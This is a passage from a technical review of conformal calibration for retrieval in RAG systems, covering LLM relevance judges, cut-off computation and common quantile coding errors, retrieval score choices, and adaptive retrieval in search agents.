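Chakraborty and colleagues used Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to label whether each chunk supported its query, and reviewed 10% of the chunks by hand. They do not report how often the reviewers agreed with the model's labels. Llama also labelled the test chunks, so their results show that the method keeps the target share of chunks that Llama labelled relevant. Coverage could still meet the target if Llama wrongly labelled chunks as relevant at the same rate in both sets.

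Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CAS*, calibrated retrieval for a model that runs its own searches. They took 150 questions from two public datasets and had DeepSeek-V3.2 split the multi-step ones into sub-questions, giving 239 queries. DeepSeek then picked out the documents that answered each query. Many of these queries come from the same question as others, so the set carries less information than 239 separate questions would. In use, a different model writes the queries and may phrase them differently.

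How far to trust such judges depends on how often they agree with people. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Fernandes and colleagues found values of 0.32 to 0.53 between three language models and the human labels. *TRUE* (2025) reports about 0.20 to 0.45 on other data, with higher agreement after merging the four grades into two.

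LLM judges mostly err by accepting passages they should reject. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on yes-or-no judgements. The models accepted 19–45% of passages against the human label and rejected 2–11% against it. Their average confidence was over 95% whether they were right or wrong, so flagging low-confidence labels will not find the bad ones. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether retrieved text contained all the evidence for multi-step questions. The model accepted 17–19% of the texts that did not, which raised one retriever's measured success rate from 15% to 26%. These are small or older models, and the strongest current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

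Clearer instructions make the judge less lenient. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* that judges given only a query accepted many more documents than judges also given a description of what the user wanted and what counted as relevant. The description improved agreement with people even when a language model had written it. For calibration, the judge should at least see the expected answer, which the model that wrote the question can supply.

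People who check a model's labels should choose their own before seeing the model's. In an earlier Brazilian legal dataset that Fernandes and colleagues discuss, an expert reviewed the model's scores and disagreed with none. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) studied the related task of judging whether a passage supports a sentence. GPT-4o's labels matched people's 56% of the time when people labelled from scratch and 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. Where the two disagreed, an independent human agreed more often with GPT-4o, so human labels contain errors too.

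### What a wrong label costs

For at-least-one coverage, let s be the similarity of a question's best answer chunk, r the similarity that the judge records, and t the cut-off. The user needs s to reach t, but calibration guarantees only that r does, with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose that for a share ε of questions the judge accepts a wrong chunk ranked above the real answer, so that r > s. For all other questions r ≤ s, and whenever r reaches the cut-off, s does too. Therefore

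P(s ≥ t) ≥ P(r ≥ t) − P(r > s) ≥ 1 − α − ε.

With α at 10% and ε at 5%, true coverage can fall to 85%. In the hospital's set of 200 questions, about 180 recorded similarities reach the cut-off. In the worst case, ten of these belong to wrong chunks and the real answers all lie below the cut-off, so only 170 questions are truly covered. A wrong label doesn't reduce coverage if the real answer also reaches the cut-off. A developer who wants to be sure of 90% coverage can calibrate with α at 5%, which leaves 5% for the judge's errors. This approach works only if ε is below 10%.

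Overlooking a good chunk has the opposite effect. If the judge overlooks the best chunk for ten of the 200 questions, it may record much lower similarities for them, which land among the lowest 20. These ten take up half of the allowed misses, so the cut-off drops until only about ten questions with truly low similarities fall below it. True coverage rises to about 95%, and the system retrieves the extra text needed for a 95% target on every user's question.

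For all-evidence coverage, the two errors have the opposite effects. The recorded number is the similarity of the lowest-scoring relevant chunk, so overlooking that chunk sets the cut-off too high, while accepting an irrelevant one can only lower it. A lenient judge can therefore reduce at-least-one coverage, but with all-evidence coverage it mostly wastes space on extra retrieved text.

To estimate ε, a person needs to read only the recorded chunk for each question and decide whether it contains the answer. If 20 random checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 error-free checks to bring that limit below 5%. With 200 questions, it may be simplest to read all 200 chunks and continue down the ranking wherever the judge was wrong. Checking only the lowest similarities would miss the harmful errors, because those occur on questions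 that appear to pass.

### Keeping the data apart

Rouzrokh and colleagues say that calibration questions should ideally be separate from those used for tuning, but allow a developer to reuse the validation set. Reuse is risky because if a developer picked the embedding model for doing well on certain questions, the similarities for those questions are probably higher than for new ones. Training the embedding model on them makes this worse. In both cases the cut-off ends up too high.

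All questions about the same document should go in the same set, either tuning or calibration. Ten generated questions about one leaflet share its vocabulary, so a model trained on five of them has an advantage on the other five, even though the questions are different.

The split between calibration and test questions depends on how people will use the system. If users will keep asking about the same documents, a random split is suitable, since repeated questions about the exam calendar are part of normal traffic. Questions from one person should still stay on the same side of the split; Kucia and Gawlik's 322 questions came from only 89 students. If users will ask about new topics, each topic should go entirely to one side, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' split. This is a harder test, and the number of topics matters more than the number of chunks.

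The developer must also decide beforehand how to treat questions that the collection cannot answer. Leaving them out limits the guarantee to answerable questions. Counting them as misses can make the target unreachable, as it would in Warsaw if the 49% of questions without a single source were all unanswerable.

### Checklist

- Set the calibration questions aside before tuning anything.
- Use real questions if there are any, and otherwise ask people like the future users.
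- Test a cut-off based on generated questions on at least 50 real ones.
- Match the mix of topics to what users ask, not to what the collection contains.
- Decide whether unanswerable questions count.
- Give the judge the expected answer and a written rule for what counts as one.
- Have a person check at least 59 recorded chunks without seeing the judge's labels, and subtract the error rate from α.

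## Computing the cut-off

For at-least-one and all-evidence coverage, each calibration question supplies one similarity, and the cut-off is one of these similarities. The developer sorts them and counts to a position that depends only on the number of questions and the error rate. This takes a few lines of code, but several common mistakes change the coverage without producing an error message.

### The rule

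With n calibration questions and an error rate of α, let

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The cut-off is the k-th smallest nonconformity score, and the system keeps every chunk whose score is at or below it. If the score is minus the similarity, this means taking the k-th highest similarity and keeping every chunk that reaches it. If k is larger than n, there is no finite cut-off and the system has to return everything.

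Suppose a developer has twenty questions whose answer chunks have these similarities:

0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76, 0.74, 0.72, 0.69, 0.64, 0.52

| Error rate | (n + 1)(1 − α) | k | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.9 | 19 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 19.95 | 20 | 0.52 |
| 4% | 20.16 | 21 | None |

A finite cut-off requires at least 1/α − 1 questions, where α is the error rate. The minimum is 9 questions for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Twenty questions are too few to guarantee a 96% success rate, which requires 24. For the hospital with 200 questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 181, so the cut-off is the 20th lowest similarity.

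With so few questions, the cut-off changes in large steps. Any error rate from 9.6% to 14.2% gives a cut-off of 0.64, and just below that range it drops to 0.52.

### Why the rule gives the promised coverage

The proof needs only a count of positions. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

1. Add the new question's answer chunk to the twenty calibration chunks and rank all 21 by similarity. Nobody knows the new chunk's similarity yet, but it has some rank.
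2. Exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to 21 equally likely for the new chunk.
3. The new chunk passes the cut-off exactly when its rank is 19 or better. At rank 19 it lies between the 18th and 19th calibration chunks, so it still beats 0.64. At rank 20 it lies just below 0.64 and fails.
4. The probability of passing is therefore 19/21, or 90.5%.

In general, the probability is k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than 1, so coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

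In the proof, the new chunk is ranked with the other 20, so there are n + 1 = 21 possible ranks. A developer who takes 90% of 20 and sets the cut-off at the 18th similarity, 0.69, gets coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%.

### Coding errors

Using a library's 10th percentile of the similarities as the cut-off can set it too high. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, interpolates between neighbouring values by default and returns 0.685, which is above the correct cut-off and can lower coverage to 85.7%. The error shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 500 questions, leaving out the correction lowers coverage only to about 89.8%.

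A worse mistake is to take the percentile from the wrong end of the list. In step 3 of *CONFLARE*, Rouzrokh and colleagues sort the similarities from highest to lowest and pick the item at the position that matches the error rate. That is the right end, though they omit the n + 1 correction. But their printed pseudocode sorts the list in descending order and then calls a percentile function with 1 − α. If that function counted 90% of the way down the list as given, it would return 0.69. Library functions usually sort the list in ascending order themselves, which undoes the first sort. NumPy's quantile function would return 0.881, which only two of the twenty answer chunks reach, so someone who asked for 90% coverage would get 10–14%.

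The released package may not have this problem. Its sample run reports a cosine distance, and a larger distance means a worse match, so Rouzrokh and colleagues would be right to take the upper percentile of distances.

Even changing the sign of the scores can move an uncorrected cut-off. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise on whether the 90th percentile of a list is always the negative of the 10th percentile of the negated list. It is not when αn is a whole number. By the textbook's definition, which does not interpolate, the 10th percentile of the twenty similarities is 0.64, but the 90th percentile of their negatives is −0.69, not −0.64.

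The Python code in the standard tutorial errs in the other direction. Angelopoulos and Bates call NumPy's quantile function at the level k/n with the option "higher". NumPy counts positions from zero and places this level at (n − 1)k/n, which is 18.05 in the example. It rounds up to position 19, which holds the twentieth score, so the cut-off is 0.52 instead of 0.64. The lower cut-off is safe, and with hundreds of questions one extra place hardly matters. In a second listing, for checking coverage, a misplaced bracket makes the code divide by n before rounding. The level becomes 1 at any ordinary error rate, so the code returns the worst calibration score. With 500 questions, this would give coverage of 99.8% whether the developer asked for 90% or 60%.

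| Calculation at α = 10% | Cut-off | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.64 | 90.5% |
| Interpolated 10th percentile | 0.685 | 85.7–90.5% |
| Interpolated 90th percentile | 0.881 | 9.5–14.3% |
| NumPy's "higher" option at k/n | 0.52 | 95.2% |

Sorting the list and picking the k-th item avoids all of these errors:

```
ranked = sorted(similarities, reverse=True)
k = math.ceil((n + 1) * (1 - alpha))
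cutoff = ranked[k - 1] if k <= n else -math.inf
kept = [c for c in chunks if c.similarity >= cutoff]
```

The third line applies when k exceeds n. A developer who instead caps k at n to avoid a crash would use a cut-off of 0.52 at an error rate of 4%, and coverage would be 95.2% rather than the intended 96%.

### Ties and coarse scores

The last line of the code keeps chunks whose similarity is at least the cut-off, while Rouzrokh and colleagues, in step 4, keep only chunks whose similarity is higher than the cut-off. With full-precision cosine similarities this makes almost no difference, because a new chunk rarely has exactly the same similarity as the chunk that set the cut-off.

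Whether to keep chunks that score exactly at the cut-off matters a great deal when scores are coarse. Suppose a language model grades chunks from 0 to 3, and of twenty answer chunks, twelve get a 3, seven get a 2 and one gets a 1. At an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the nineteenth-best grade, which is 2. Keeping chunks graded 2 or more retains 19 of the 20 answer chunks, while keeping only those graded above 2 retains 12.

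With "at least", ties never push coverage below k/(n + 1), as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, but they can push it well above. With the same grades and an error rate of 40%, the cut-off is still 2, so the system keeps about 95% of answer chunks when the developer asked for 60%. No cut-off on a four-point scale can do better. With "greater than", coverage has no lower limit, because if every answer chunk had the same grade, none would pass.

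Jenkins and Cardei suspect that something similar raised their measured coverage above its target. They point to the clustering of many of their scoring model's probabilities near the top of the scale, and to differences between claims in how much valid evidence they have. With about 2,000 calibration claims, rounding k up can add at most 0.05 percentage points, far less than the overshoot.

A developer can break ties by adding a tiny random number to every score, both in calibration and in use. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this restores the upper limit on coverage. In retrieval, however, the same question may then bring back different chunks on different days, which could confuse users.

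Rounding can create ties. If the search engine reports similarities to two decimals, some new answer chunks will have a similarity of exactly 0.64. Rounding the cut-off up, say from 0.637 to 0.64, excludes the chunk that set it. The safest approach is to store the cut-off at full precision and to take the calibration similarities from the same search engine that will serve users, since some engines compress vectors, which changes the similarities slightly.

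### How coverage varies between calibration sets

The 90% guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a developer usually has only one set, computes one cut-off from it and may use that cut-off for months. If the twenty questions in that set happened to be easy, the cut-off will be too high for every user until the next calibration.

For independent questions and continuous scores, the size of this effect follows a known distribution. Replace each calibration score by the share of all possible answer chunks that score at least as well. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the scores have. The true coverage of the cut-off is the k-th smallest of n such numbers, which has the distribution

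Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

Its mean is k/(n + 1), as in the proof, and its standard deviation is

√[ k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) ].

At an error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Calibration questions | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that it is below 90% | Chance that it is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 points | 39% | 18% |
| 150 | 2.4 points | 46% | 3% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 48% | Less than 0.1% |
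| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 48% | Practically zero |

More data improves the fourth column but not the third. The rule aims for average coverage of just over 90%, and roughly half of all calibration sets give coverage below that average, however large they are. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, call coverage far below the target a bad calibration event. With 30 calibration cases, they put the chance of coverage below 85% at about 15%, and below 80% at about 4%.

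The number of questions needed depends on how large a shortfall the developer can accept. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 for most purposes, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compares sets of 100 and 1,000 on synthetic data, and finds that the usual guarantee describes actual coverage fairly well at 1,000. Few RAG developers will have 1,000 carefully labelled questions. With 150, a developer can reasonably expect coverage between 85% and 95%. Halving the spread takes about four times as many questions, so going from 150 to 500 narrows it more than going from 500 to 1,000.

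These figures assume the questions are independent. Ramos and colleagues show that dependence within the calibration set changes the distribution. If each person contributes several similar questions, as may have happened in the Warsaw survey, the true spread is probably wider than the formula gives.

### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

A developer who cannot accept an even chance of falling below 90% can ask for more. The stricter guarantee has two numbers, the error rate α and a second rate δ for unlucky calibration sets:

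P(true coverage of the cut-off ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With α at 10% and δ at 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets give a cut-off with true coverage of 90% or more. Statisticians call this a training-conditional or PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction already satisfies it for suitable pairs of rates, so the developer only has to pick a different position in the sorted list.

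The position comes from a binomial calculation. Let m be the largest number for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m) ≤ δ.

The developer then sets the cut-off at the (m + 1)-th lowest similarity, so that at most m calibration questions fall below it. A cut-off that missed more than 10% of questions overall would be unlikely to miss so few in the calibration set.

With the twenty similarities, even a cut-off with no misses is not enough. A cut-off that truly misses 10% of questions would show no misses among twenty with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, which is more than 5%. The stricter guarantee therefore has no finite cut-off here, and it needs at least 29 questions. For larger sets, with α at 10% and δ at 5%, the positions are:

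| Calibration questions | Ordinary cut-off | Stricter cut-off | Average coverage of the stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15th lowest similarity | 9th lowest | 94.0% |
| 500 | 50th lowest | 39th lowest | 92.2% |
| 1,000 | 100th lowest | 85th lowest | 91.5% |

The stricter guarantee means retrieving more text for every question. With 150 questions, the developer has to aim for 94% coverage to be confident of 90%. The extra four points come from the hardest questions, where similarities are lowest and lowering the cut-off further may let in many irrelevant chunks. In *TRAQ*, where the guarantee also covers the generated answers, Li and colleagues found that the stricter version raised the average number of distinct answers per question from 14.2 to 21.5 on one dataset at a 90% target.

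Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which runs the ordinary rule with the error rate lowered by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), but it wastes a lot of data. With 500 questions, it lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.5% and gives the 22nd lowest similarity as the cut-off, while the binomial calculation gives the 39th. With 150 questions, it lowers the error rate almost to zero, which leaves no finite cut-off. The binomial calculation takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the simpler formula.

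Even a cut-off with true coverage of 90% can, by chance, miss the answers to more than 10 of the next 100 questions. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to pick the position that can also account for this variation, so that the guarantee applies to the share of questions covered in a future batch of fixed size. This suits a contract that requires a certain coverage rate for each month's questions.

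The stricter guarantee is most useful for a system that will run for a long time on one small calibration set. If a developer recalibrates every week with fresh questions, some sets will be lucky and others unlucky, and the ordinary guarantee holds on average over those weeks.

### Testing the cut-off on held-out questions

A developer with enough labelled questions can hold some out of calibration and count how many of them have an answer chunk that passes the cut-off. The resulting rate needs a confidence interval, because the held-out questions are a sample too.

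Suppose a cut-off computed from 150 questions keeps the answer chunk for 174 of 200 held-out questions, or 87%. The 95% Wilson interval for this proportion runs from 81.6% to 91.0%, so the cut-off's true coverage could still be 90%. If the cut-off instead kept the answer chunk for 870 of 1,000 held-out questions, the interval would be 84.8% to 88.9%, and the developer could conclude that the true coverage is below 90%.

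That would not mean that the code is wrong, since an unlucky calibration set could produce the same result. To check the procedure, the developer has to allow for both samples at once. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that, without ties, the number of covered test questions follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the proof requires only exchangeability. Angelopoulos and Bates give its standard deviation, which for measured coverage on m test questions is

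√[ k(n + 1 − k)(n + 1 + m) / (m(n + 1)²(n + 2)) ].

With 150 calibration and 200 test questions, this is 3.2 points, so a result of 87% is unremarkable. With 1,000 test questions it is still 2.6 points, because a larger test set does not reduce the noise from the small calibration set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) warns that a small test set adds its own noise. With 50 test questions, the figure rises to 4.9 points.

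The formula also helps readers judge whether a published result could be due to chance. The largest overshoot that Jenkins and Cardei measured, 5.4 points for refuting evidence, came from about 1,200 test claims at a target of 80%. If their calibration set held a similar number of claims with refuting evidence, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a further check that needs no new labels. The developer shuffles all the saved scores, splits them into calibration and test parts, computes the coverage, and repeats this at least 100 times. The average coverage should be close to k/(n + 1). A cut-off taken from the wrong end of the list would give coverage of 10–14%. This check can detect coding errors, but it cannot detect a difference between the questions and those of real users, because shuffling makes the two parts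 exchangeable. Detecting that difference requires held-out questions from real use, with labels that somebody has checked.

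## Choosing a score that keeps the retrieved set small

The cut-off rule works with any score, but a poor score means retrieving far more text to reach the same coverage. *Streamlining Conformal Information Retrieval via Score Refinement* (Intrator, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares several scores on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. Plain cosine similarity needed 231 documents per claim to reach 91% coverage, while another score using the same embedding model needed 31.

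### How hard questions enlarge every set

Suppose two people use the hospital's system. One asks "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult?" and the other types "grapefruit ok?" The longer question resembles many chunks about ibuprofen, while the short one does not closely resemble anything. The six most similar chunks for each might have these similarities:

| Rank | Ibuprofen question | Grapefruit question |
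|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 (answer) | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.45 (answer) |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

A cut-off that keeps both answers can be no higher than 0.45. At 0.45 the grapefruit question gets two chunks, but the ibuprofen question gets all six, even though the search engine ranked its answer first. In a large collection it could get hundreds. Intrator and colleagues say the sets are large because similarities differ in scale between queries, and the queries with low similarities determine the cut-off for all the others.

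The same problem can arise within one question if a system searches with several embedding models. *Any2Any* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) matched driving scenes by text and by laser scans. A similarity of 0.5 was higher than 55% of the laser-scan model's scores but at the very bottom of the text model's range, so a single raw cut-off can't work for both models.

One remedy is to calibrate a separate cut-off for each type of question. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) does this for image searches, because a single cut-off gave uneven coverage across types of query. But the system has to recognise the type before it searches, and each type needs its own calibration set. Changing the score is easier because it adjusts to each question without extra labels.

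### Four scores from one list of similarities

Let s₁ be the highest similarity for a question, s₂ the next highest, and so on down the candidate list. The four scores below all keep the top of this list and differ only in where they cut it off.

With raw cosine similarity as the score, the retriever keeps every chunk with sᵣ ≥ t, where t is the cut-off. A chunk's score doesn't depend on the other chunks, and a question that resembles nothing in the collection can get an empty set.

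A calibrated count uses only the ranks of the chunks and ignores their similarity values. For each calibration question, the developer records the rank of the first answer chunk, then takes the k-th smallest of these ranks, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before. If that rank is r, the system retrieves the top r chunks for every new question. This works like the usual top-k rule, except that a coverage target determines the number of chunks.

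*Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the count also needs fewer labels. With the hospital's 200 questions and an error rate of 10%, k is 181. A labeller checks the top chunk for every question, then the second chunk for each question still without an answer, and so on. The labeller can stop when 181 questions have an answer, because the rank reached by then is the count. The other 19 questions, whose answers rank lowest, need no more reading. In tests with 40 calibration queries from TREC, a series of search evaluations, and a target of 80%, this method took an average of 174 checks instead of 265 and gave the same count.

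Adaptive prediction sets turn the similarities into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

pᵣ = exp(sᵣ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The score of a chunk is the running total p₁ + … + pᵣ, and the system keeps each chunk whose score is at most the cut-off. *Show, Don't Ask* (2026) uses this score for image search. The set is small when one candidate stands out and large when many are about equally similar.

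The shares depend heavily on the temperature T. Cosine similarities lie close together, so at T = 1 the top ibuprofen chunk gets a share of 20% and the sixth gets 15%. The running total then depends mostly on the number of chunks, which makes this score almost equivalent to the calibrated count. At T = 0.1, the top chunk gets 56% and the sixth gets 4%.

Intrator and colleagues propose dividing each similarity by the highest one for the same question and then discounting it by rank:

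score = (sᵣ / s₁) × 1 / log(1 + r^λ)

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect which chunks pass. With base 2, the top chunk always scores 1. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the discount. At λ = 0 there is no discount, and at λ = 1 the factor is 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10. The discount is useful when many chunks are nearly as similar as the top one. If forty chunks have at least 95% of the top similarity, a cut-off of 0.94 on the undiscounted ratio keeps all of them.

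For the two questions above, the scores give these sets:

| Score | Strictest cut-off that keeps both answers | Chunks for ibuprofen | Chunks for grapefruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.45 | 6 | 2 |
| Calibrated count | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive prediction sets, T = 0.1 | 0.62 | 1 | 2 |
| Ratio to the top similarity, λ = 0 | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| Ratio with rank discount, λ = 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 2 |

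The ratio works well here because the ibuprofen answer is also the most similar chunk. If a misleading chunk scored 0.82 and the answer ranked fifth, with 0.58, the answer's ratio would be only 0.71, and including it would require lowering the cut-off to 0.71 for every question.

Dividing by the top similarity also discards its original value, which, if low, may mean that the collection has no answer. The top chunk always scores 1, so the system always returns something. Intrator and colleagues assume that the collection holds at least one relevant document for every query. Both the ratio and the adaptive sets depend on the other chunks in the list, so adding a document to the collection can change the scores of the rest.

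### Set sizes on three benchmarks

Intrator and colleagues tested these scores on SciFact, on FiQA (financial questions) and on FEVER. For each query they took the 2,000 most similar documents as the candidate list. The table gives the average number of documents per query with the embedding model BGE-large-1.5, and the measured at-least-one coverage in brackets:

| Benchmark and target | Raw cosine | Adaptive sets | Calibrated count | Ratio with discount |
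|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA, 90% | 418 (89%) | 120 (89%) | 90 (87%) | 57 (86%) |
| FiQA, 95% | 846 (94%) | 477 (94%) | 259 (92%) | 190.5 (92%) |
| SciFact, 90% | 231 (91%) | 31 (91%) | 31 (91%) | 14 (85%) |
| SciFact, 95% | 761 (97%) | 91 (92%) | 91 (92%) | 30 (89%) |
| SciFact, 97% | 1,211 (98%) | 276 (95%) | 279 (95%) | 161 (97%) |

Raw cosine similarity is the worst choice in almost every row. At a 95% target on FiQA, it returned 42% of the candidate list. Even the calibrated count, which returns the same number of documents for every question, cut that by more than two thirds. On SciFact, the adaptive sets were almost the same size as those from the calibrated count, as a temperature near 1 would produce.

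The embedding models date from 2023, so the absolute set sizes are out of date. On FiQA, every set was smaller with E5-Mistral, the larger of the two models in the study. The choice of score still made about a sevenfold difference with that model, since the 95% target took 459 documents with raw cosine and 67 with the discounted ratio. On SciFact, some sets grew with the larger model. For example, the calibrated count at the 95% target rose from 91 documents to 150, although its coverage also rose, from 92% to 99%.

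The discounted ratio often fell short of its target, most visibly on SciFact, where coverage was 85% instead of 90%. Chance alone could explain that shortfall, because SciFact had only 150 calibration and 150 test queries, which gives measured coverage a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. Intrator and colleagues also used SciFact to choose λ, aiming to make the sets as small as possible. If they used the calibration queries to choose it, the cut-off would tend to be too strict.

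Neither explanation accounts for the shortfall on FEVER, where coverage was 87% at a 90% target. With 6,666 queries for calibration and as many for testing, the standard deviation of coverage is about half a point. Dividing by the top similarity without any discount, which leaves nothing to tune, also gave 87%. On FEVER and FiQA, the study seems to have used the benchmarks' own splits instead of a random one, so the calibration and test queries may not have been exchangeable. But SciFact was split randomly, and the undiscounted ratio still covered only 86% there at a 95% target, almost four standard deviations too low. The calculation may therefore contain an error.

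A score that falls short of its target coverage returns smaller sets partly for that reason, so scores should be compared at equal coverage. On FiQA, the ratio and the count both reached 92% coverage, but the ratio needed 190.5 documents and the count needed 259, so the ratio saved about a quarter. On SciFact, the ratio needed 30 documents to cover 89%, while the count covered 91% with 31, so most of the ratio's apparent advantage of 14 documents over 31 disappears. The calibrated count is a strong and very simple alternative, and developers should try it before anything more elaborate.

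### Scores from a model that reads the chunk

An embedding model encodes the question and the chunk separately. A model that processes them together can estimate relevance more accurately, and its estimate can serve as the score. Unlike the ratio and the count, this score can also change the order of the chunks.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared the two approaches. One score was cosine similarity from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For the other, GPT-4o rated each chunk's relevance from 0 to 1. They calibrated on 1,440 chunks from NeuCLIR and tested on 740, and did the same with 1,710 and 560 from RAGTIME. Both scores met their targets for per-chunk coverage. On NeuCLIR they also had Llama 3.3-70B write answers from the kept chunks, and measured these with ARGUE F1, which compares an answer with facts that people had listed in advance:

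| Target coverage | Score | Text removed | ARGUE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 0% | 0.69 |
| 95% | Embedding | 22.2% | 0.72 |
| 95% | GPT-4o | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | Embedding | 35.0% | 0.70 |
| 90% | GPT-4o | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | Embedding | 52.8% | 0.68 |
| 80% | GPT-4o | 57.8% | 0.68 |

At a 95% target, filtering by GPT-4o's ratings removed twice as much text as filtering by embeddings. The main benefit was a shorter prompt, since the answers hardly changed. The gains at 95% and 90% were statistically significant but at most 0.03, and at 80% the answers were about as good as without a filter.

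The abstract's "2-3×" reduction is larger than the table supports. Removing 22.2% of the text shortens it by a factor of 1.3, and removing 58.0% shortens it by a factor of 2.4. The embedding score reached a factor of two only at the 80% target. Across both collections, GPT-4o's ratings removed up to 70%, a factor of 3.3, so the "2-3×" figure describes the better score in favourable conditions.

The comparison with uncalibrated rules doesn't show that calibration keeps more relevant text for the same length of prompt. On NeuCLIR, the fixed cosine threshold of 0.50 kept only 76% of the relevant chunks and removed 35% of the text. The calibrated embedding score removed the same share of text at a 90% target. Both rules apply a single threshold to cosine similarity, so if they used the same embeddings, they should have kept nearly the same chunks. Some of the difference in relevant chunks kept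 may come from the averaging method, since the 76% is an average over questions and the calibrated figure pools all chunks.

Ratings are coarse, so many chunks tie. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the share of text removed with GPT-4o changed in jumps, and relaxing the target from 90% to 80% removed no additional text. Averaging several ratings should help, because averages take more distinct values. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* reports 2026 tests of sentence filtering on seven datasets, in which averaging an ensemble's scores removed more text at a given coverage than other ways of combining them, and stayed closest to the target. Ratings also require a language model to read every candidate, including those it rejects, so filtering shortens only the final prompt.

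A reranker usually needs less compute. It is a smaller model, often called a cross-encoder, that reads the question together with each candidate chunk and outputs a relevance score. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that finds the scientific papers behind social media claims. In that system, reranking 20 to 100 candidates gave similar results, with 50 slightly the best. For conformal retrieval, the developer calibrates on the reranker's scores instead of the cosine similarities. These scores may also differ in scale between questions, so a count or a ratio can still help, though the ratio only makes sense for positive scores.

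Jenkins and Cardei tested how much the quality of such a model matters by replacing their usual model for judging whether a passage supports a claim with a weaker one and recalibrating. At a 90% target, recalibration kept coverage at 87.7%, but the average support set roughly doubled, from 3.26 passages to 6.71. The slight shortfall in coverage persisted when they repeated the experiment with five different samples. Recalibration could not make the weaker model's verdicts reliable, and the share of correct verdicts on the claims fell from 90% to 52%.

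### Sizing retrieval inside a search agent

A search agent is a language model that decides when to search and what to search for. In *CAS*, Zhu and colleagues train such agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and use adaptive prediction sets to decide how many documents each search returns. The temperature is 0.01, so small differences in similarity have a large effect. Each search returns one to five documents, and the agent can search up to four times per question.

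They trained agents based on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with different error rates for retrieval. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference:

| Retrieval rule | Average documents per search | Single-step accuracy | Multi-step accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 35% | 2.4 | 0.476 | 0.294 | 0.372 |
| α = 20% | 3.4 | 0.498 | 0.328 | 0.401 |
| α = 5% | 4.8 | 0.504 | 0.234 | 0.350 |
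| Always 3 documents | 3 | 0.490 | 0.313 | 0.389 |

The strictest error rate gave the worst overall results. It helped slightly on questions that need one fact, but multi-step accuracy fell from 0.328 to 0.234. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distracting text. That is plausible because documents accumulate over several searches, but the drop is large for only 1.4 extra documents per search. Each row is a separately trained agent, and Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Changing a training setting unrelated to retrieval also moved multi-step accuracy, to as low as 0.273, so part of the drop may be variation in training.

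At the default α of 20%, adaptive sizing raised overall accuracy by only 0.012 over always returning three documents. The full system improved on Search-R1, an earlier agent, by 0.065, so most of that gain did not come from adaptive sizing.

The coverage guarantee is doubtful here. With a maximum of five documents, an average of 4.8 means at least 80% of searches returned all five. If a sixth document met the cut-off, the limit removed it, and the 95% guarantee no longer applied. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the retrieved sets contained the needed document. The 2.6-point margin of error they give for their 239 calibration queries is one standard deviation, so even under ideal conditions true coverage could easily be 75% or 85% at the 80% target.

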